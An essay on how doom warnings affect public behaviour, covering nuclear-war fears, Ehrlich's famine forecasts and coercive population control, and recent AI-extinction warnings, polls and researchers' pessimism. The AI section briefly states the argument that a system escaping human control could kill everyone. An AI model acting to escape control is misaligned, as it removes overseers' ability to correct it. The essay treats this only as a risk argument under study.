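Fear does not generally seem to silence people. One poll from late 1981, cited by Overpeck (2012) in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, found that three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, and the anti-nuclear movement grew fastest in the early 1980s.

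The nuclear freeze movement's central demand came from Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher. Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. In 1979 Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how quickly the idea spread. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze passed it. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against.

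On 12 June 1982 the movement held a rally in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982) reported a crowd of more than half a million, while *Remembering June 12* (The Nation, 2007) put it at about a million. Even a million was fewer than 1 in 200 Americans, and the Freeze petitions had about 2.3 million signatures, or 1 American in 100. Nearly three-quarters of the public supported a freeze, but only a small minority signed a petition or attended the rally. The referendums did not raise turnout either. Ranney (1983) found that average turnout on the freeze questions was 37.6 per cent, slightly below the 40.2 per cent for all referendums that year.

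Fear may have silenced some people, but it did not silence the country. Sandman and Valenti thought the Freeze drew millions because it offered credible hope, and that by 1985 many of those people no longer found hope in it. This fits Witte's model, in which frightened people act when they believe in the remedy. But Sandman and Valenti were sympathetic observers and did not measure anyone's hope. Wittner's account of the decline is more political. The Senate rejected a freeze resolution, Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984, and news coverage fell away after 1983. By the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

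### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Roughly 100 million people watched. The White House communications director predicted it would leave many with "a sense of hopelessness", and campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped it would win them supporters. Doctors kept their schedules clear for the following day. But according to Overpeck, the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

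Because everyone knew the film's broadcast date in advance, researchers could plan surveys around it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the broadcast. People's views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift, and no new movement followed. The only surprise was that President Reagan gained support, since many people had expected the film to discredit his arms build-up.

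Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, used questionnaires to measure the feelings of 37 viewers. Average anxiety, on a standard scale from 20 to 80, rose from 41 just before the film to 55 just after it, and depression and hostility scores rose too. Three days later, the 19 who returned their forms were roughly back where they had started, though the other 18 may have felt worse. Men's anxiety rose slightly less than it had in an earlier experiment with a film about accidents in a woodworking shop.

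Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt more passive about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say that they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film. Mann's argument implies that people who feel this way will do less.

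Part of the explanation may be that nuclear war was on most people's minds for a few weeks. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched, so the controversy probably caused some of them, and the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Intending to act is also easier than acting. People did ring anti-nuclear organisations, but mostly to ask for information.

Reagan, the film's most influential viewer, watched it a month before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, quotes the claim that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The dates cast doubt on this claim. According to Wittner, Reagan first declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, nineteen months before the broadcast and shortly after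 senators had introduced the freeze resolution. Overpeck found no immediate effect of the film on Reagan's foreign policy. Wittner instead credits the antinuclear movement, and his case is stronger, though he sympathises with the movement and also gives much of the credit to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

### What set activists apart

The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of what ordinary Americans thought about nuclear war. She published the details in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and a better-known review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, in 1987. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. In effect, they gave themselves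 roughly one chance in three of dying in a nuclear war. Yet they said they seldom worried about it, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they favoured a nuclear freeze.

Fiske compares the public to a friend who had cancer and faced similar odds, and who went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial. Lifton would call it denial. Fiske explains the public's inaction without assuming suppressed fear. Most people pay little attention to politics, and they doubted that anything they did would affect nuclear policy. If they were right, she argues, their inaction was not irrational. She also warns that researchers who are frightened themselves may too readily assume that everyone else is suppressing the same fear.

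The activists thought about nuclear war more often than other people did, typically for several minutes a day, and pictured it in concrete detail, with people screaming and buildings on fire. They also had a stronger sense of political efficacy, the belief that citizens can influence what governments do. In some of the studies they thought nuclear war was more likely than other people did, but they believed it could be prevented. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent the war but that they could live through it. They reported little worry and had little sense of political efficacy. One survey also identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought that war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and that they should do some good in the meantime.

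Efficacy may result from activism as much as cause it. Activists had friends and relatives who approved of their activism, and many had campaigned on other issues before. Panel studies would help settle this, but the field has rarely been organised enough to run them. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 suitable articles published since the end of the Cold War, and only some sign that researchers were moving beyond scattered, one-off studies.

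### Two books about too many people

The warnings about overpopulation carried a greater danger than fatalism. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The book sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television.

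Famines in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, killed a few million people, a terrible number but nothing like the forecast. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests across Asia. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and there is more food per person than there was then. (Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon about the price of metals.)

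*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was based on a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built it for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would probably then fall suddenly, but that people could still choose a stable future. Their standard scenario puts the decline in the first half of the twenty-first century, not by 2000 as critics often claim. The Australian physicist Graham Turner reported in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed that scenario fairly closely. But someone who expected no collapse would also have predicted steady growth up to 2000, so the match is weak evidence that the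 decline will follow.

### Harmful action

In the United States, Ehrlich's readers mostly responded by changing their own lives. Thousands joined Zero Population Growth, an organisation he co-founded, and some decided to have fewer children. American birth rates fell, but they had been falling since the late 1950s.

In India, the government forced population control on its citizens. Ehrlich had supported a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children, and wrote, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, officials set sterilisation quotas and withheld pay from teachers who missed them. Police rounded up men in some villages. Surgeons sterilised more than eight million people in one year, and a government inquiry later received reports of nearly 1,800 deaths. Gandhi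 lost the next election, and vasectomy has been rare in India since.

Ehrlich did not cause this by himself. India had had a family planning programme since 1952, and Western governments and lenders had been pressing it to go faster. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), describes an international network of experts and donors who shared the same alarm. China had a more direct link to the world of *The Limits to Growth*. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), a missile scientist named Song Jian met European researchers in 1978 who were applying the mathematics of control systems to population, and he brought the approach home. His projections of a Chinese population in the billions helped to persuade leaders to adopt the one-child policy, which lasted until 2015 and involved millions of forced abortions and sterilisations. Other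 scholars think the leadership had already decided. The average number of children per woman in China had already fallen from nearly six to fewer than three during the 1970s, before the policy began, and birth rates in Thailand fell about as far without compulsion.

These warnings succeeded by the standards of research on fear appeals. The planners believed in both the threat and the remedy, and they acted to reduce the danger rather than to calm their fear. But experimenters choose remedies that help the recipient, such as tetanus injections. People can believe just as strongly in a cruel remedy, and the belief may be easier to hold when somebody else suffers the harm. Warnings that disaster is certain and time has run out also make it harder to argue for slower and kinder methods.

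### Crying wolf

Critics of doom narratives also argue that failed warnings make later ones less credible. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts of environmental catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the predicted dates of 48 had already passed. They worry that such forecasts erode trust in science, but a list of failed forecasts doesn't show whether trust fell.

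The best evidence of lost credibility comes from tornado warnings. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions and found that tornadoes killed more people where more of the warnings had been false alarms. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But those residents had heard the same agency give the same warning many times. People who learned in 1980 that Ehrlich was wrong about famine had not learned much about climate scientists, and most Americans still worry about global warming. Sceptics quote Ehrlich, but many would probably have found another reason to doubt. A failed warning is likely to do most damage to the credibility of the person who gave it and of anyone who sounds just like them.

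### When success looks like a false alarm

Some warnings turn out to be wrong because people act on them, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936. His example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever poorer, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped to make it false.

The thinning of the ozone layer is the clearest modern case of a warning that led people to prevent most of the damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. Most of the damage never came, but scientists can estimate it because they know the chemistry and can measure the gases in the air. A NASA team calculated in 2009 that without controls two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065.

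The Year 2000 bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that it had been a hoax, and their best evidence is that countries such as Italy spent much less and also had few problems. But those countries often used software that American firms had already repaired, and the faults that engineers missed caused real errors. In Sheffield, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

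When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, defenders of the warning can say that it led people to avert it. One test of this defence is whether the warner said that action could make a difference. Ehrlich's forecast fails this test, because he said that no crash programme could prevent the famines, and India was already importing the new wheat seed before his book came out. Earlier, more cautious warnings of famine have a better claim, since they had helped persuade American foundations to pay for the plant breeding.

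No such calculation is possible for nuclear war, because several explanations fit the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty-one years since Nagasaki. Lifton gives some of the credit to the anti-nuclear movements and some to "dumb luck", while supporters of deterrence credit the weapons.

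## What have warnings of human extinction from AI done to the public?

Warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity are much newer than warnings about nuclear war and have reached a mass audience only since 2023. Their proponents argue that companies are trying to build systems far more capable than humans, that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, and that a system that escaped control could kill everyone. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies trying to build such systems. The public therefore hears about the danger partly from people who profit from the technology, which was never the case with Ehrlich's warnings about famine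 or Caldicott's about nuclear weapons.

### The Coxon episode

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Earlier posts saying much the same had drawn far fewer views. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

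Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. One is that Coxon's audience was already angry with AI companies. In February and March, polls on AI data centres had shifted from an even split to majority opposition. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right. It may not be much evidence about the post itself either, since early luck with X's algorithm can start a cascade.

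### What Americans believe

Days after the resignation, Politico polled 2,064 American adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported even greater concern about human survival.

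Most Americans were worried before Coxon resigned, though. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) was published three years earlier. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 voters that ended in June, three months before his resignation.

| What Americans said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | Reuters, May 2023 |
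| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters | The Argument, May to June 2026 |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% of voters | The Argument, May to June 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune, September 2026 |
| The same, "almost certain" | 17% | The Express Tribune, September 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |

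People's answers depend a lot on the question. Many agree that AI could end humanity, or that the possibility concerns them, but far fewer call it likely. An undated American study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that most people rejected the idea that AI will take over the world. None of the polls in the table asked the same question shortly before and shortly after Coxon's post, so we can't tell from them how many minds he changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a broader question, and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

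Changes since 2023 are clearer, and they differ by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. President Trump has since played down the danger, and his supporters may have followed him. Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that citing the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Still, the political gap is much narrower than on climate change. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters.

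General unease about AI has grown for reasons besides extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, well above the 37 per cent of 2021 but the same as in 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent said AI does more harm than good, compared with 31 per cent in 2025 and 40 per cent in 2023. Opinion has changed most among adults under 30, and in Gallup's surveys the share of them who said this rose from 27 to 47 per cent in two years. Large majorities in both surveys expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and neither set of published results mentions extinction.

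### Alarmed, but are they fatalists?

Landymore calls the 17 per cent who are "almost certain" fatalistic. They are pessimists, but pessimists can still act. Vera was 80 per cent sure of her flood and still collected signatures. In the same poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risk, and 31 per cent wanted to continue. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. People who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to support that, though agreeing with a pollster takes little effort.

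It is harder to explain why people give the subject such low priority. In The Argument's survey, only about one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues. Those who did not made up a quarter of all voters. Similarly, Americans in the 1980s gave themselves a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear war but seldom worried about it.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. This fits his finding that voters opposed banning automation except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where AI has already arrived. But the magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far, because someone with a sick parent and a rent increase may put health care and prices first and still care a good deal about AI.

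### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings have a different objection from Mann's. They accept that the warnings get attention, but think they draw it away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI escaping human control, others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a comparison group read none.

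The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, this concern rose slightly. In the second, those who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, as the critics predicted. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter more, by 0.11 points. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

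The experiments are good evidence about readers, but the critics are often talking about institutions. A survey respondent can be very concerned about everything at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as leaving open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

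### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain the argument that AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

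The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or leaves humanity permanently powerless, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median could move only by a whole range, from 40–60 to 60–80. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

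This resembles the curve for repeated trivia, where early exposures increase belief the most. It could also mean that newcomers were easier to persuade because they didn't know the counterarguments. Either way, the audience was very different from the public, since it already put the danger at fifty-fifty, and the comparison leaves out half of the attendees. The others answered minutes after the talk, when some may have felt they should agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers.

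The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded". Their answers are therefore like Vera's 95 per cent, the chance of a flood if the council does nothing, rather than her overall forecast of 80. A listener could answer 70 per cent and still expect governments to step in. The talk doesn't seem to have made the audience feel that action was pointless, since the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Nobody followed up to see whether they did anything about the risk.

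### Jobs and trust in democracy

Most of the experiments on political participation deal with a milder fear than extinction, that AI will take people's jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the average answer was only slightly pessimistic, at 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*.

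The researchers then ran experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and another 1,200 in the United States. Some participants considered a future in which AI removes more jobs than it creates, and others a future in which it creates more than it removes. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and was less willing to take part in politics related to AI. Because every participant considered either a bad future or a good one, the comparison can't show whether the bad one put people off or the good one encouraged them.

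*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement on AI and jobs, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a neutral group read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 per cent. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. Good news about jobs therefore went with less willingness to engage in this experiment, but with more in the study discussed above. The two studies measured different things, and signing a petition takes less commitment than political engagement in general, but together they give no firm ground for blaming pessimism for disengagement.

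Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people did what they said they would. About 43 per cent said they would sign a petition on Change.org, and about 3 per cent did when the researchers gave them the link. A three-point difference in what people say they will do might therefore produce very few extra signatures.

In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people who expected AI to replace workers favoured taxing and regulating the technology. They may think these policies would work but doubt that the political system will deliver them.

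### Should campaigners stop talking about extinction?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people who warn of extinction should talk to the public about something else. They say that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and give three reasons. People avoid thinking about death, which is close to fear control in Witte's model. They underestimate exponential growth. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, as a parent can with the story of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

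In one study, 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time from a set of 18 and chose the most and least compelling of the four. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and last or next to last in most groups of voters.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them moved people. Nobody saw just one message or none at all, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone signed anything or wrote to anybody. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about the top-ranked message. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. If Granulo and colleagues are right, that message could even make some people withdraw.

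The researchers have an interest in finding that the right theme will mobilise people, because they work on campaigns. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to involve the public in AI risk, and a third author works for a campaign agency. But they believe that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious motive to disparage messages about it. Their historical evidence is weaker than their survey. They cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, although the surveys taken on the night it was shown found no shift in opinion.

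They wrote in November 2025, and the best evidence against them came in the following year, in the response to Coxon's warning of extinction. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A British Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. No earlier warning of extinction had drawn such a quick response from both American parties. Amodei, Altman and Musk then called for a slowdown, perhaps partly because of the same alarm, although all three had spoken about the risk for years.

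Ordinary people have mostly acted by opposing data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centre construction that summer.

Extinction warnings did little to cause this. Opinion had turned against data centres about six months before Coxon resigned, and in one poll 77 per cent of Americans were worried about electricity prices. If Lichtenberg is right about the angry audience, anger about data centres made people more willing to listen to Coxon.

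A campaign may not have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about nearer harms. People in Engagious' research supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Someone who wants a "kill switch" for AI because they fear extinction can sign the same petition as someone who wants one because a chatbot frightened their daughter. Extinction warnings may matter most for people who can write laws or set a company's plans, while warnings about nearer harms may matter most for the much larger number of people who vote.

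### "Nobody can stop it"

People who warn of extinction from AI describe what will happen if companies carry on. Saying that companies will carry on whatever anyone does is a different claim, and it is fatalistic even if the speaker welcomes it. Effective accelerationists, a movement of AI enthusiasts that formed online in 2022, believe nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well embrace it. Company executives say that if they held back, a rival or China would build the same thing. Some of the most pessimistic critics agree with them that no government will act in time.

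Like the Idle Argument, this treats a forecast as a reason to do nothing, even though the forecast already includes a guess about what voters and governments will do.

The executives' version is stronger, because it concerns what one company can do alone. Suppose four companies are racing and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of building a system that kills everyone. If one stops, the total risk falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it falls from 34 to 27 per cent. Extinction can happen only once, so the more likely the other companies are to cause it, the less one company achieves by stopping. If all four stop, the risk falls to zero, from 97 per cent in the first case and 34 per cent in the second. A company's claim that stopping alone would be useless is therefore a reason to want a treaty or a law, but people who hear only that claim may conclude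 that a treaty or a law would be useless too.

These polls covered danger and policy, so they don't show how many people believe that AI is unstoppable. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar belief in research across five countries, where people saw technological change as something that happens to them. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) quotes Granulo's suggestion that people might think differently if they heard that AI's future is "not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. His experiments varied what AI would do to jobs, but not whether anybody could change that. A direct test would give everyone the same bad forecast, then tell half that it will come true regardless and tell the other half about the 75 data centres that local opponents blocked or delayed.

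## How have people who work on AI risk handled their own pessimism?

Some of the people who have spent longest trying to prevent a catastrophe from AI think they will probably fail. They have had to decide whether to keep working anyway, and have argued about it publicly for years, mostly on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In 2026, employees of AI companies began to state their own fears openly.

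### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and would not even try very hard. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

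Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people in the field stop tying their emotions to whether humanity survives and aim to help it die with more dignity. He defined dignity as an increase in the log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1. A project that doubles the odds of survival adds one point of dignity, whatever the odds were before.

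| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise a 0.1 per cent chance of survival to about 51 per cent. Yudkowsky, who measured "dignity" by such gains, accepted that enough of it would mean nobody had to die, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

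Eliezer Yudkowsky meant his "death with dignity" idea partly as a guard against despair. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how people tend to lie in bed depressed, or spend a large technology salary on short-term pleasures, when nothing they try has a decent chance of success. Someone who measures progress in percentage points sees a year's hard work add a tenth of a point and wonders why they bothered. If they measure the proportional change in the odds instead, they get the same credit for the same proportional improvement as a person who started from 50 per cent.

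Changing the unit doesn't make the work equally valuable, though. Doubling the odds of survival raises the chance of survival about 170 times as much when that chance starts at 50 per cent as when it starts at 0.1 per cent, and anyone who could spend the year on something else has to take that into account. Yudkowsky seems to have done so. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival looked close to 50 per cent, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

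Yudkowsky also wanted to prevent rash acts. People who think everyone is about to die may talk themselves into a wild scheme, reasoning that they may as well assume it will work because they are dead if it doesn't. He objected that they rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan needs three convenient things to be true, and each has a 20 per cent chance, it can work in fewer than one case in a hundred. He similarly argued that lying or breaking the law to save the world would not work in practice, so people would be giving up their ethics for nothing.

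The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that, whatever the odds, making dignity the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up" and would make him fight less hard. Another said it had brought them to tears, and a third that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment. These are anecdotes from people who felt strongly enough to write, but they show how differently the same bleak message can affect people who already care about the subject.

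The forecast was serious, though some readers hoped that the date meant it was a joke, and Yudkowsky ended by teasingly letting them believe so if they wished. In 2022 he was a doomist about AI, since he thought catastrophe was coming and that it was all but too late to prevent it, but he still told people to keep trying.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish took Yudkowsky's forecast and goal as given but objected to the name "dying with dignity". When he searched for that phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win.

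Suppose a card player will lose on the next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 40 left in her deck, a 5 per cent chance. She should set up the table so that either card wins if she draws it, because playing safe would only make the defeat look more respectable. She can do this carefully and wholeheartedly while knowing that she will probably lose.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI is so hard to control that nothing she does will help, and a 10 per cent chance that the problem is manageable. If it is manageable, a technical project would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and work on a treaty would raise it by 2. Averaged over both possibilities, the project adds 0.5 points and the treaty work adds 0.2. She can choose as if the problem were manageable, because if it isn't,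 her choice makes no difference.

But this only works if the hard case is hopeless. Suppose the treaty would also add one point in that case. Its value is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points, more than twice that of the technical project. A researcher who is used to thinking as if the problem were manageable will wrongly choose the technical project, and she may not notice the mistake because the manageable world is much nicer to think about.

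Ladish admitted that his phrase might encourage this kind of self-deception. He thought it reasonable to work on something any successful plan would need, even if the rest was unlikely to come together, but not to pretend that a favourite plan would succeed. He also pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, while people working on AI first have to find out whether they have any outs. One reader replied that the advice then amounts to learning more about the game, which people would know to do without the card metaphor.

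Ladish himself said the two strategies were identical and only the mindset differed. The disagreement was therefore about which words keep people working without making them fool themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving each version to half of a group of researchers and checking a year later what they had done, so both sides relied on what worked for them.

### What the pessimists did next

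MIRI became more active in public after 2022. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the following year.

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had written that getting people to listen was not the main problem. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. An international shutdown would answer that objection because it would bind every company at once. MIRI's leaders remained very pessimistic, but they had moved from a remedy they no longer believed in to one that seemed at least possible.

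*The Atlantic* reported in August 2025 that Soares was not paying into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason for not doing so. Yet both men held senior posts at organisations that try to prevent the catastrophe. Another person, who had come to expect powerful AI about 20 years sooner than before, compared the change to a terminal diagnosis. They started taking antidepressants, threw more parties, moved towards a career in AI and gave money only to efforts against extinction, but kept saving for retirement.

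These cases suggest that people may give up on their own distant future without giving up on everyone's, though they can't show how common any of this is.

### Burnout and dread

The best figures on distress come from a survey of people working on AI safety, which Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Sixty-eight per cent had trouble switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout, 56 per cent guilt and 54 per cent anxiety. Hopelessness or depression was much less common, at 29 per cent, and 22 per cent reported a fear of death. Just over half said these problems had hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

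Most of these people sound overworked rather than fatalistic, because someone who thought the work was useless would have little reason to feel guilty about resting. But the survey doesn't include people who had already left, and those people may well have been the most hopeless.

Fear of extinction may not be the main cause of strain among people who work on AI safety. In surveys of early-career academics, about a quarter report symptoms of depression and about half have considered leaving because of their mental health, though the questions differ between surveys. Jobs in much of AI safety are insecure, as they are in academia. Organisers of the field's training programmes expected to offer more than 2,000 temporary research fellowships in 2026, while a 2025 estimate put the number of full-time jobs at organisations devoted to AI safety at about 1,100. A young researcher may be worried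 about superintelligence, about funding, or about both.

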